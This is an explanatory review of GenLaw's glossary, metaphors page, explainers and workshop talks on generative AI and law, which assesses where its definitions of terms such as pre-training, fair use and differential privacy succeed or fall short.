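# GenLaw's glossary, explainers and recorded talks on generative AI and law

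## What GenLaw published, and why it began with vocabulary

GenLaw, short for Generative AI and Law, is a group of machine-learning researchers and legal scholars that began with a workshop in Honolulu in July 2023. Generative AI means software that produces text, images or sound on request. By that summer, writers, artists and programmers had sued several of the companies that make it, and courts would need an explanation of how it works. GenLaw's website, genlaw.org, holds a glossary, a page of metaphors, a reading list, explainers for beginners and links to material from its workshops. Most of it is meant to help lawyers and engineers mean the same thing when they use the same word.

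Two terms come up throughout. A model is a mathematical tool that turns an input into an output, and numbers called parameters determine how it behaves. Engineers set those numbers by running an automatic procedure on examples, which are called training data.

A. Feder Cooper, Katherine Lee and James Grimmelmann have led the group. Cooper and Lee were doctoral candidates in computer science at Cornell University when it started, and both were also affiliated with Google's research arms. Grimmelmann is a professor at Cornell Law School and Cornell Tech who writes on digital copyright and Internet law. In announcing the workshop, GenLaw (2023) listed five more organisers, including David Mimno, an information scientist at Cornell, and Deep Ganguli, who led the Societal Impacts team at the AI company Anthropic.

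### The Honolulu workshop and its sponsors

The first day, 29 July, was open to everyone at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large annual research meeting. Lee, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *2nd Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw ’24)*, put the attendance at over 400. Two copyright scholars, Pamela Samuelson of Berkeley and Mark Lemley of Stanford, spoke in the morning, followed by Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI. The afternoon covered free speech and privacy, and each half of the day ended with a panel. Grimmelmann, in *GenLaw*, the running notes he posted on his blog, records that Lee and Cooper opened with two goals. The first was a common language, so that everyone would agree on what a "model" is by the time they left. The second was a set of shared research directions.

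On 30 July about forty participants met away from the conference for a series of roundtables. The group's main publication, *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023; from here on, the 2023 report), is based on those conversations rather than the public talks. It sets out what the participants thought the new field most needed. All 35 authors took part in the workshop.

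Much of the money came from the industry being discussed. The acknowledgments list Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as sponsors, along with Schmidt Futures, Cornell Law School and ML Collective, but give no amounts. Three of those companies were in court at the time. By Grimmelmann's account, Samuelson told the Honolulu audience about suits against OpenAI, against Microsoft over the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and against Google's parent, Alphabet. Lemley, who argued that training on copyrighted works is and should be lawful under US law, was a lawyer for the image-generation company Stability AI in one of the cases.

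The litigants disagree about some of the words GenLaw set out to define, especially "memorization", so it is fair to ask who paid for the glossary, although the answer does not make any definition wrong. The report's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, as well as many academics with no company post and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They signed with the proviso that neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim.

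### What went wrong in conversation

Lawyers and engineers both rely on terms of art, which are words whose precise meaning within a profession differs from their everyday meaning. The trouble at the roundtables arose when people from one profession didn't recognise that a word was a term of art in the other, or recognised it but misunderstood the meaning.

"Pre-training" was the clearest case. Engineers use the term for the large first stage of training, which uses an enormous collection of text or images, often scraped from the web. This produces a base model, which they then fine-tune by training it further on smaller, more carefully chosen data. The first stage is called pre-training because more training comes after it. Cooper and colleagues report that the legal scholars had assumed the term meant preparing the data, a separate job that comes before training.

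Mistaking pre-training for data preparation is an easy error with serious consequences. Much of a model's general ability comes from pre-training, and a single run can cost millions of dollars, so a developer does it only once or a few times. Engineers also use most of the scraped material at this stage. Lemley had said the day before that an occasional infringing output would not end the industry, but that a ruling against training on copyrighted works might. A lawyer who confuses pre-training with data preparation therefore misunderstands the step that such a ruling would affect most.

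According to Grimmelmann's notes on the public day, Brundage described development as "pre-training and fine-tuning", and gave a timeline for OpenAI's model GPT-4 in which pre-training ran until August 2022, with testing and fine-tuning afterwards. A listener who took pre-training to mean collecting and cleaning data could have followed all of this without noticing the mistake. In their blog summary of the report, Cooper and colleagues count the discovery among the workshop's "ah-ha moments", and say it made the importance of pre-training much more apparent.

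Even engineers don't distinguish sharply between pre-training and fine-tuning. The authors insist that pre-training is training, but they concede that the line between it and fine-tuning depends on how companies happen to organise the work. If one company releases a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third fine-tunes the result, there is no fact of the matter about whether the third started from a "pre-trained" or a "fine-tuned" model.

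Many of the technologists, in turn, misunderstood the legal term "harm" and used it for any bad outcome. In law, a harm is an injury of a kind that courts recognise, and a plaintiff may have to show one to sue or recover damages. An engineer's list of a model's harms may therefore include many that no court would act on, and a lawyer may read the same list as a set of legal claims. The lawyers could tell that "pre-training" was unfamiliar and guessed at its meaning, but people are unlikely to look up "harm" because it is an ordinary English word.

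Privacy caused less trouble, although the two professions are further apart on it. Both groups came to Honolulu knowing that they differed, and had read each other's work with that in mind. Computer scientists often work with formal definitions such as differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the results of a computation. Lawyers tend to ask which social norms and expectations apply in a given setting and whether someone has broken them. One legal expert at the workshop said that the wish to quantify concepts like privacy can itself cause significant problems.

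This is why Cooper and colleagues worry more about the differences that nobody has noticed. People who don't realize they use a word differently won't stop to translate or ask, so each draws conclusions that the other never meant. Cooper and colleagues say that these hidden conflicts hampered their work together and that they reached common understandings "often only after many false starts". A shared vocabulary can therefore be useful without settling every definition. Where a term can't be defined precisely, they want people at least to know that it is ambiguous.

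The evidence for all this is thin but believable. It consists of the organisers' and participants' recollections of one event, with two worked examples of unnoticed confusion and no count of how many people shared either. It carries some weight because the people confused were specialists who had chosen to spend a day on the subject.

### Three remedies

Besides defining vocabulary, the 2023 report explains what is technically new about generative AI, sorts the legal issues into a rough taxonomy and proposes a research agenda. Its authors put the shared knowledge base first because they expect generative AI to raise legal problems on the scale of those that came with computers and the Internet, and they think the two professions can't handle such problems unless they understand each other.

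A glossary is the most direct remedy for confusion over terms. Cooper and colleagues wanted theirs to serve as both a textbook and a reference. It points out terms with technical or multiple meanings and gives short definitions for people who lack expertise in law, machine learning or both. But readers won't look up a word unless they suspect it has a meaning they don't know. The report partly addresses this by linking glossary terms in its text, so readers can see that a word like "harm" has an entry. The links don't help someone who comes across the word in a court filing.

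They also recommend well-made metaphors because both professions already think with them. Lawyers compare a new case with an old one, and engineers borrow words like "neuron" and "learn". But a poor metaphor can do damage. On the public day, Lemley complained that plaintiffs were calling the image generator Stable Diffusion a "collage" technology, and he asked the technical community for better ways to describe it. They argue that even an imperfect comparison is useful if the reader also learns where it stops being accurate.

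The last recommendation is to keep current, by which they mean following the business as well as the science. In their view, myths flourish when outsiders do not know who makes what. They describe four arrangements:

- companies that offer a hosted service straight to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT;
- companies that build another firm's hosted model into their own products;
- products that start from models or datasets anyone can download;
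- firms that work at a single point in the chain of production, for instance by labelling data.

The distinctions matter in law because they bear on who controlled what. They are also the part of the report that goes out of date fastest. Even in 2023, the authors admitted that they could not tell from press releases how the question-and-answer company Quora was connecting its chatbot service, Poe, to Anthropic's models.

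The report is written for people who already know a little about the subject, such as a machine-learning researcher who has heard of some of the lawsuits or a lawyer who knows a phrase like "large language model". The glossary is meant for non-experts, so it has to make sense to people with less background than the rest of the report requires.

Most of the discussion in Honolulu concerned US law, which limits the glossary's legal terms more than its technical ones, since a term like "model" means the same thing in any country. Fair use is an American doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. Lemley reminded the audience that other countries have narrower exceptions or have not considered the question, and that the larger legal risks might therefore lie abroad.

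### What is on the site, and how it stands in 2026

The explainers came first. GenLaw planned four parts, on training data, copyright, model training and likely future directions. It wanted each profession to learn the other's basic concepts before the two argued about where their fields intersect. Articles, workshop records and the 2023 report followed over the next year.

| Date | Resource |
|---|---|
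| July 2023 | "The Devil is in the Training Data", the explainer series |
| July 2023 | "Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation", a law-review article by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, with a shorter blog version |
| 29 July 2023 | Honolulu workshop: recording and Grimmelmann's liveblog |
| 14 November 2023 | The 2023 report, with the glossary as Appendix A and further metaphors as Appendix B; both are also separate web pages |
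| 15 April 2024 | Washington workshop on evaluating generative AI: recording and liveblog |
| July 2024 | "The Files are in the Computer", an article by Cooper and Grimmelmann on copyright and memorization |
| 27 July 2024 | Vienna workshop: recorded talks and liveblog |
| Undated | Suggested reading |

Some of these are not on genlaw.org. The Vienna recordings are on ICML's website, and the liveblogs are on Grimmelmann's blog. Grimmelmann (2024) also announced a draft of the last article there, in *The Files are in the Computer*.

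The group's description of itself changed over the same months. In their summary of the 2023 report, Cooper and colleagues said they were turning GenLaw into a nonprofit for research, education and discussion across disciplines, and meant to look beyond the United States. By April 2024 it had become the Center for Generative AI, Law, and Policy Research, or the GenLaw Center. On its home page, the center now put the evaluation of AI systems first and promised metrics and methods of measurement. Its Washington workshop, held with Carnegie Mellon University, Georgetown and the Center for Democracy and Technology, focused on evaluation. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Convenes Experts in Evaluating Generative AI* described policy briefs from the event as forthcoming. The Vienna workshop that July was in line with the plan to look beyond the United States, with speakers from the European Commission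 and the British data-protection regulator.

The 2023 report called its glossary a starting point that would be updated on the website, but there appears to be no GenLaw publication or event dated after July 2024 to suggest that the work continues. A third-party copy of The GenLaw Center's home page has the same self-description and lists three workshops, the last in Vienna. The copy is undated and may be older than the current page, so on its own it is weak evidence that the site hasn't changed. There are other signs of inactivity. ICML had a workshop on AI and law in July 2026, but none of GenLaw's organisers were among those who ran it (Fan, Fehr and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Law Workshop*). Cooper, whom Stanford RegLab's *A. Feder Cooper* names as a co-founder of the Center, has since become an assistant professor at Yale.

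## How the glossary defines its terms, and where the definitions fail

The glossary in the 2023 report identifies ambiguous words, such as "attention", "harm" and "algorithm", and briefly defines key concepts for non-experts. Cooper and colleagues did not try to capture the full complexity that an expert would see in each concept.

The contents list has 75 headings, of which 45 cover machine learning and generative AI, 6 cover open and closed software, 14 cover intellectual property and 10 cover privacy. Six of the machine-learning headings (fine-tuning, pre-processing, regurgitation, reward, vector representation and weights) are only cross-references, which leaves 69 with text of their own. Some terms are oddly placed, such as "harm" under intellectual property and "tort", a civil wrong that causes injury, under privacy, though both concepts apply across much of the law.

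The technical entries are also much fuller. "Model" gets five paragraphs and a worked example, while "fair use" gets two sentences. The glossary has no entry for "generative AI", even though that is GenLaw's subject, or for "artificial intelligence". Leaving them out may have been wise. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), Aspen Digital's handbook for people who draft and interpret legislation, starts from the premise that AI has no single correct definition, and that the choice of wording affects what a law covers and who enforces it. GenLaw mostly defines the parts of the technology, and engineers agree more about how to define those.

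### Entries that work

The entry for "model" starts with a tool that reports whether a temperature is above or below average for a particular place. The entry gives no figures, so suppose the past readings for New York are 10, 14 and 18 degrees. Training means averaging them, which sets the model's single parameter to 14. A saved copy of that number is a checkpoint. Inference means applying the model to a new reading. For a reading of 17, the program subtracts 14 and returns "above" because the result is positive. A version trained on a warmer city might have a parameter of 25, and it would return "below" for the same reading.

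A lawyer who follows this example has learned four technical terms and how they relate. But the example misleads in one respect, because nobody could recover the three original readings from 14, while a neural network can have billions of parameters and may retain some of its training examples almost exactly. The glossary covers this retention under "memorization".

The same entry distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-4 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that contains it, along with a user interface and filters on inputs and outputs. The difference could matter to a judge deciding what to order, since a company can sometimes stop an unwanted output by changing a filter without changing the model.

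Readers would not think to look up some words, such as "objective". In machine learning, an objective is a mathematical function that scores the model during training. The glossary's entry on language models, which predict the next word in a text, helps to illustrate this. After "It is raining", such a model might give "outside" a probability of 70% and "inside" 5%. A common scoring function takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word was "outside", the penalty is about 0.36; if it was "inside", about 3.0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce these penalties across the dataset.

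A goal, by contrast, is what the developers want, typically a model that does well on material it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody can write this as a function to maximise. The distinction helps lawyers avoid misreading engineering papers. A paper may state that a model's training objective is to produce the same next word as the training text. In ordinary English, that sounds like an admission that the company set out to copy, but it only describes how the model is scored.

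The entry on pre-training, the term that the legal scholars in Honolulu had misread, includes an explicit warning not to confuse it with data curation or pre-processing. Those have their own entry, with examples such as deleting near-duplicates and stripping the menus from a web page. According to the pre-training entry, developers have a strong incentive to collect as much data from as many sources as they can, because a base model is most useful when it can support many applications. Fine-tuning tends to need only hundreds to thousands of examples. The entry's one flaw is that the warning comes in the last sentence of four paragraphs, where a hurried reader may miss it.

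"Harm" is the best of the legal entries. It introduces "standing", the right to bring a lawsuit in federal court, which people may lack if they have suffered no individual harm. According to the entry, for example, having one's details exposed in a data breach may not be a harm by itself, but the cost and trouble of cancelling credit cards are recognised harms. The law is less settled than that. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to guard against an injury that is not certainly impending, and lower courts have disagreed about how this applies to breaches. Still, an engineer who reads the entry will know to ask a lawyer before writing "harm" in a report.

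The entry for "open model" describes a dispute over what counts as open-source but does not settle it. Machine-learning researchers call a model open-source when its developer has released the software needed to run it and a trained checkpoint that anyone may download and use under its licence. The developer may keep the training data and even the training method secret. Groups including the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to this usage. They said it leaves out freedoms that programmers have associated with the term for over two decades, including the freedom to inspect and modify software.

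The glossary is less careful in distinguishing open models from closed ones. Under "checkpoint", the minimum for an open-source model is the public release of a checkpoint and the code to load it, with no mention of a licence. Under "closed model", a model that the public can inspect but not freely use counts as closed. A model with a public checkpoint and loading code but a licence that restricts its use is therefore open under the first entry and closed under the second.

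### Fair use and the other legal entries

Fair use is the main defence of AI companies in American copyright cases. The entry describes it as permission for limited use of copyrighted material, typically in teaching, research and news reporting, and lists three considerations: the purpose of the use, its scope and the amount of material used. The US Copyright Act, in 17 U.S.C. § 107, lists four factors:

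1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. the amount and substantiality of the portion used;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The glossary omits the second and fourth fair-use factors, and the fourth has turned out to be central. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Stephanos Bibas, a federal judge in Delaware, ruled in February 2025 against a start-up that had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. He found two factors in favour of each side but gave the most weight to the fourth, which went against Ross because the company meant to compete with Westlaw. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit also rejected the fair-use defence in September 2026, but it distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI.

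Two rulings on generative models in June 2025, both from the federal court in San Francisco, show the gap more clearly. William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, each held that training on books was fair use on the facts before him, but they disagreed about harm to the market. When the authors suing Anthropic complained that its models would lead to a flood of competing books, Alsup answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought such a flood could cause the market harm that the fourth fair use factor covers. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of that harm, but he warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases. A reader who knew only the glossary's three considerations could not follow this disagreement.

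The glossary also makes "transformative use" look like a separate defence, available when new material is inventive and substantially different from the original. But in US law it is part of the first fair-use factor. Two months before the Honolulu workshop, the Supreme Court held in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* that new expression is not enough on its own, and that the purpose of the particular use matters too.

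The glossary defines "copyright infringement" too broadly, as covering anyone who "uses" a protected work without permission. Copyright reserves only certain acts to the owner, such as copying and distribution, so reading a borrowed book does not infringe. The entry for "damages" is too narrow because it treats them as compensation for loss. An American copyright owner who registered the work in time can choose statutory damages instead, without proving any loss. That is probably the most important fact about damages for a company that has copied millions of books, because the award is generally between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

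The entry on intellectual property as a field describes its laws as ones that "protect and promote ideas". The entry on idea and expression describes copyright as protecting the way someone expresses an idea, never the idea itself. A lawyer could reconcile the two, since intellectual property also includes patents, which protect inventions. But the first entry's examples include written works and music, which fall under copyright, and the engineers it is meant for are the readers least able to see the problem.

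Some of these faults are excusable because the entries are short, but correct versions of two entries on privacy law would have been about the same length. The California Consumer Privacy Act applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of more than $25 million when the glossary appeared, but according to the glossary it applies to all businesses that operate in California. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, consent is one of six lawful grounds for processing personal data, but the glossary's entry implies that it is always required. Another ground is "legitimate interests", on which Meta relied when it began training on European users' public posts in 2025.

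The glossary has no entry for "privacy" itself. Cooper and colleagues say they didn't attempt a definition because people have written volumes on the subject, arguably for thousands of years. They wanted only to show technologists that privacy involves more than deleting names and addresses from a dataset. The decision is defensible, but an engineer who looks up the word finds entries for "privacy policy" and "privacy violation" and no explanation of privacy. A short entry describing the disagreement, as the one for "open model" does, would have served the glossary's first purpose better.

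### Differential privacy

The entry on differential privacy is the only one that attempts to explain a mathematical guarantee, and it makes two mistakes. First, it says the guarantee comes from adding small amounts of noise, meaning random changes, to the individual examples in a dataset. Second, it says that if two datasets are identical except that one contains an additional example, anyone who saw statistics computed from them would be unable to tell which dataset was which.

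In the standard definition, differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure M, such as a program that publishes a statistic. M satisfies it at level ε if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The person running the procedure chooses ε, and smaller values give a stronger guarantee.

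Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain illness. The true count is 100 if Ann's record is in the data and 99 if it isn't. The hospital adds random noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, and sets its scale to 1/ε. If Ann is in the data, the published figure is 100 or more half the time. If she isn't, the noise has to be at least 1 for that to happen, which has a probability of ½ · e^(−ε). The last column below shows how sure an observer who started at 50% should be that Ann is in the data after seeing a figure of 100 or more.

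| ε | Largest factor allowed (e^ε) | Chance of 100 or more with Ann | Chance of 100 or more without Ann | Observer's belief that Ann is in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 50% | 45.2% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 50% | 18.4% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 50% | 0.34% | 99.3% |

All three rows satisfy the definition. The observer learns almost nothing about Ann in the first row but can be nearly certain which dataset was used in the last, so it is wrong to promise that nobody can tell the two datasets apart. A lawyer who hears that a company used differential privacy should ask for the value of ε, but nothing in the glossary would prompt that question.

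The hospital in the example added noise to the published count and left the patients' records unchanged, which is the usual approach. Randomising each person's data before anyone collects it is a special case. When engineers train a neural network with differential privacy, they normally leave the training texts unchanged, limit how much each example can influence an update to the parameters, and add noise to the update.

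A short definition can avoid both mistakes. The website Data Counterfactuals describes differential privacy as a guarantee that an algorithm's output should not change much when one data point is added. That wording makes the guarantee a property of the algorithm, and "much" allows it to vary in strength. The GenLaw entry covers the practical difficulties better. It explains that noise makes results less accurate, and that the method was designed for tables and does not transfer easily to the unstructured data used to train generative models.

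### Missing terms and promised updates

The glossary omits some terms it could have included in 2023, such as "substantial similarity" and "machine unlearning". Substantial similarity is the test American courts use to decide whether one work takes enough protected expression from another to infringe. An output can be substantially similar to a work without being a near copy of it, so engineers who check only for near copies will miss some infringements. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model. Cooper and colleagues discuss it as a research priority in their blog summary, because each example's effect is spread throughout the model and a company cannot delete it the way a website deletes a file. The glossary's entry on the right to be forgotten covers online platforms and search results but not this difficulty.

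Other gaps come from the glossary's age. It has no entry for "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a system looks up documents and adds passages from them to the model's input before it answers. This raises different copyright questions, because the text comes from a stored copy and not from the model's parameters. "Agent" is also missing, though it is the sort of word the glossary was meant to flag. Engineers use it for software that pursues a task with some independence, while lawyers use it for a person with the power to change someone else's legal position, for example by making a contract for them. A lawyer who reads that an "AI agent" bought a plane ticket may well wonder whether calling the software an agent determines who has to pay for the ticket.

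Cooper and colleagues promised updates, but none appear to have followed, so this section judges the definitions from 2023. A revised account of open models could have included the Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI, which requires developers to give detailed information about their training data.

Other organisations have revised their glossaries. The Law Society of NSW's *AI Glossary*, written for Australian lawyers, was in its second version by December 2024 and covers agentic AI and retrieval-augmented generation. The International Association of Privacy Professionals explained its changes in *Update to key terms for AI governance*. It added "compute", for instance, because unequal access to processing power had become a problem for law and policy.

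### Other ways to arrange a glossary

GenLaw lists its terms alphabetically within each part, and the layout doesn't distinguish words that are likely to mislead, such as "harm", from words like "hyperparameter", which no reader would mistake for ordinary English. Some entries also omit a second meaning. The entry for "claims" covers only the part of a patent that defines what it protects, even though the entry on damages uses "claim" in its more common legal sense, a demand made in a lawsuit.

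*Law and AI* (2026), a glossary that Fiona Campbell compiled at the law firm Fieldfisher, puts the legal and technical meanings of 26 words in adjacent columns. It defines "inference" both as a conclusion that a judge or jury draws from evidence and as the process of applying a trained model to new data. GenLaw's glossary gives only the technical meaning. Fieldfisher's entry for "LLM" lists both a Master of Laws degree and a large language model. This design is better than GenLaw's for flagging ambiguous words because readers who know one meaning see the other beside it.

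It teaches less about the technology, however, and its quality is uneven. Several words, including "stemming" and "feature", have no special legal meaning. The technical column for "evidence" repeats a definition of sampling bias from the entry on "bias". Only five of the 26 terms are also GenLaw headings, and neither "harm" nor "pre-training" is among them. The legal definitions are mostly British, so an American lawyer would need to check them.

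CoHuBiCoL, a European research project on computational law, organized its vocabularies around the links between concepts. It published one to help developers understand law and another to help lawyers understand computer science, according to the European Union's research database, CORDIS. The technical vocabulary's section on machine learning, *Data-driven*, lists related terms for each of its 19 terms. Nearly all the entries also give examples of legal software that uses the technique and suggest further reading. For example, a lawyer can go from the entry on "features" to a program that predicts court decisions.

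The legal vocabulary differs even more from GenLaw's. It is based on a study of ten foundational concepts, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. CoHuBiCoL's *Legal vocabulary* argues that nobody can understand "contract" or "tort" without first understanding ideas such as "legal effect", which lawyers often know only tacitly. If that is right, GenLaw's short definition of "tort" gives engineers a label without the reasoning behind it. But an engineer with a question about one word in a contract is unlikely to study legal theory first, and can at least learn roughly what the word means from GenLaw's entry.

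A carefully structured entry can still define its term badly. CoHuBiCoL's entry on language models describes systems that learn by filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. That fits BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, but not the chatbots that lawyers now encounter, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. GenLaw's entry explains that process correctly and is still accurate in 2026.

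## What the explainers, metaphors, reading list and talks teach

GenLaw started its explainer series to teach background that the glossary's definitions can leave out, such as who chooses training data and why a court might care. In *AI and Law*, Lee, Cooper and colleagues (2023) wanted machine-learning researchers to learn how copyright might affect their technical work, and lawyers to learn which technical details matter to a copyright analysis.

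Of the four planned parts, only the one on training data appears to have come out. The PDF of 6 July 2023 contains an introduction and one chapter, "The Devil is in the Training Data", which ends with a promise to discuss copyright next. In early 2024, that chapter was still the only one listed in the explainer series on GenLaw's home page. The series therefore introduces lawyers to datasets but lacks the planned introduction to copyright for engineers, the subject on which the glossary is weakest. A law-review article that GenLaw offered as a "bonus" to the series covers most of what the missing parts would have covered, but at more than 150 pages it is too long for a beginner's guide.

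### How people make a dataset

Early programs that produced text had no training data. The chatbot ELIZA (1966) followed rules its programmer wrote by hand. When researchers turned to programs that learn from examples, they assumed a system would need explicit knowledge of grammar, so skilled annotators marked the parts of speech and sentence structure in news and government documents.

That practice faded because larger datasets produced better models, and large models could learn the patterns without labels. In the 2010s researchers began scraping single websites, including one that supplied 11,000 self-published e-books, and then moved on to samples of the whole web. Image datasets grew too. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1999, has 60,000 images, while LAION-5B, from 2022, has 5.85 billion.

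Lee and colleagues call datasets "manufactured objects" because people choose which sources to include and then which filters to run on them, even when a dataset has 5.85 billion pictures, too many for anyone to look at. The creators of The Pile, a public dataset for language models, chose to include medical papers, legal texts and computer code, so a model trained on it will have learned from all three.

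Filters involve just as much judgment. If a developer wants to leave out "toxic" text, someone has to decide what counts as toxic. Automatic tools make odd mistakes, as when Facebook's moderation system flagged the Declaration of Independence as hate speech. The developer will probably sort the text with a small model, which needs training data too. One popular method of judging quality treats Wikipedia and books as examples of good text and the general web as bad. Some researchers would keep part of the toxic material because they think a model has to have seen it to recognise it.

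Developers could test these choices by training the same model with and without a given source, which engineers call ablation testing. But full runs are too expensive to repeat for each choice, and results from small models don't always carry over to large ones, so many choices go untested. Lee and colleagues point out that training at this scale is itself a choice, since developers could build smaller models that they understood better. A lawyer who has read the chapter and is told "we trained it on the Internet" will ask which sources and filters the developers used, and why.

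A talk at the Vienna workshop updates the chapter to 2024. In *GenLaw 2024*, Grimmelmann (2024) reports that Kyle Lo of the Allen Institute for AI said at least 80% of the data comes from organisations that crawl the web, such as Common Crawl. Open data is running out because more websites now refuse crawlers or charge for access. Lo also said that developers who delete duplicate text may unintentionally delete many websites' terms of service.

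Anyone citing the chapter's figures should check them first. The chapter lists "Chinchilla" among language datasets, but Chinchilla is a model built by DeepMind, and GenLaw set out to prevent this sort of confusion. The size given, 5.3 terabytes, is also too low. Lee and colleagues calculated it from an earlier model, Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That was 12.8% of a 10.5-terabyte collection, or about 1.34 terabytes. They treated Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens as four times as much, but the true ratio is about 4.7, which gives roughly 6.3 terabytes.

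They also describe the image collection ImageNet as having 14 million pictures in 1,000 classes. The full collection has more than 21,000 classes, and the familiar 1,000-class version has only about 1.3 million training pictures. These errors don't affect the argument, because nobody could inspect either five or six terabytes of text.

### "Public domain" and "publicly available"

The chapter's most useful legal distinction, made in a footnote, is between works in the public domain and works that are publicly available. A work in the public domain has no copyright, perhaps because the term has expired, so anyone may copy it for any purpose. American judicial opinions are an example. A publicly available work is one that anyone can get at, but it may still be under copyright. Fan fiction on the website Archive of Our Own is free to read, for example, but its authors keep their copyrights.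 An engineer who describes scraped web pages as "public data" may mean only that they are publicly available, while a lawyer on the other side could take this as a claim that nobody owns them.

A work can be available online without its owner's consent. One Twitter user posted all of *The Fast and the Furious* in two-minute clips, and a scraper could have collected the film without its operator knowing. Hackers posted Sony executives' stolen emails. A dataset's creator may know which website an item came from but not who wrote it or whether the site had permission to publish it.

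Lee and colleagues apply their own distinction loosely. They describe the 2010s as a shift away from "public domain data", although their earlier examples include licensed news articles, which were never in the public domain. They also count government records, such as European Parliament transcripts, as public domain. The American statute excludes only US federal government works from copyright, and some other governments, including Britain's, hold copyright in what they publish.

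### The generative-AI supply chain

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, begin with the question of whether generative AI infringes copyright and decline to give a yes or a no. They posted the article in 2023, and the *Journal of the Copyright Society* published it in 2025. Their objection is that "generative AI" covers too many products, built by too many different people, for one answer. They divide the process into eight stages and call the whole the generative-AI supply chain:

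1. People create books, pictures, software and other works.
2. Someone turns those works into computer files.
3. Dataset creators collect the files and select from them.
4. A developer pre-trains a base model.
5. The same developer, or another, fine-tunes it.
6. Someone releases the model for download or builds it into a service.
7. A user enters a prompt and the system generates an output.
8. Developers align the model and the system, meaning that they adjust both towards aims such as helpfulness, safety and obeying the law.

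The stages don't strictly follow their numbered order. GenLaw's shorter blog version explains that most companies begin alignment before release, and that outputs often return to the third stage as new training data.

Separating the stages helps clarify legal questions. If an artist wants a drawing removed from an image generator, an order to remove it would require different actions at each stage and may have to go to a different company. At the dataset stage, the curator can find the file and delete it, though people who have already downloaded the dataset will keep their copies. Once a developer has trained a model, there is no file to delete, and the safest course is to retrain from scratch, which is usually too expensive for one drawing. A company that runs the model as a service can filter its outputs, but the filter has to catch future pictures that may resemble the drawing in different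 ways.

The division is useful even when one company handles several stages, because the legal answer can differ from one stage to another. Judge Alsup's fair-use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* covered the training but not the company's permanent library of pirated copies, which he treated as a separate use.

Lee and colleagues describe three possible relationships between the user and the system at the generation stage. The user may be in charge, with the system as passive as a web host. The system may be in charge, with the user like someone who unwittingly buys a pirated book. Or they may be partners, like a patron who commissions a copy of a painting and the artist who paints it. None of these is right in every case. Someone who types "snoopy" into an image generator has asked for the cartoon beagle. But GenLaw's blog version also shows a generated picture of an archaeologist who looks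 like Indiana Jones. The prompt contained neither his name nor the features that make him recognisable, so that user looks much less responsible.

The article describes four results that courts could reach: no liability, liability only for outputs, a duty to act on owners' notices, or a ruling that models themselves infringe. A duty to act on notices could be hardest on developers of open models, who can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The authors doubt that courts would choose no liability, since companies could then launder copyrighted works through a model. They make few other predictions. The framework helps a court identify who did what, but the judge still has to decide whether it was lawful.

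### Five metaphors

GenLaw's *Metaphors* considers where each of five comparisons from the Honolulu discussions fails. It also directs readers to the glossary and a page of further resources.

Engineers say that they "train" a model, which suggests training a dog with treats. The comparison is right in that training rewards outputs close to the desired ones. It fails because a dog moves on to harder tricks as it masters easy ones, while a model usually has no such curriculum and the formula for its reward stays the same. Curricula have become more common, though. Meta, for example, finished pre-training its Llama 3 models in 2024 on a small amount of higher-quality text.

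Talk of "training" a model leads easily to talk of "learning", which GenLaw calls the most common anthropomorphic metaphor in the field. GenLaw attributes the comparison between models and children to engineers' use of the word "learning". Both children and models are good at imitating examples. But developers can improve a model by making it larger, which has no parallel in a child's development, and children form abstract ideas that go beyond statistical patterns in what they have seen.

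The comparison with children has mattered most in court, for a reason GenLaw does not mention. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Chhabria rejected Alsup's analogy with schoolchildren because teaching schoolchildren does not enable one person to produce countless competing works. His objection to the volume of output would hold even if children and models learned in the same way.

GenLaw criticizes the collage metaphor most strongly, which the plaintiffs used and Lemley had complained about. Nobody selects and arranges pieces of existing pictures to make an output, and the system doesn't access its training pictures when it generates a new one, though the result can look like a collage. Some figures from the talks support this. In Grimmelmann (2024), in *GenLaw DC Workshop*, the computer scientist David Bau puts Stable Diffusion's training data at about 100 terabytes and the model at about 4 gigabytes.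 Lemley had mentioned two billion training images, which would leave an average of two bytes for each, about enough to store two letters of text, so the model can't contain them all. It could still store a few pictures almost whole, however, and GenLaw accepts that a model may encode what particular examples look like and in effect recreate them.

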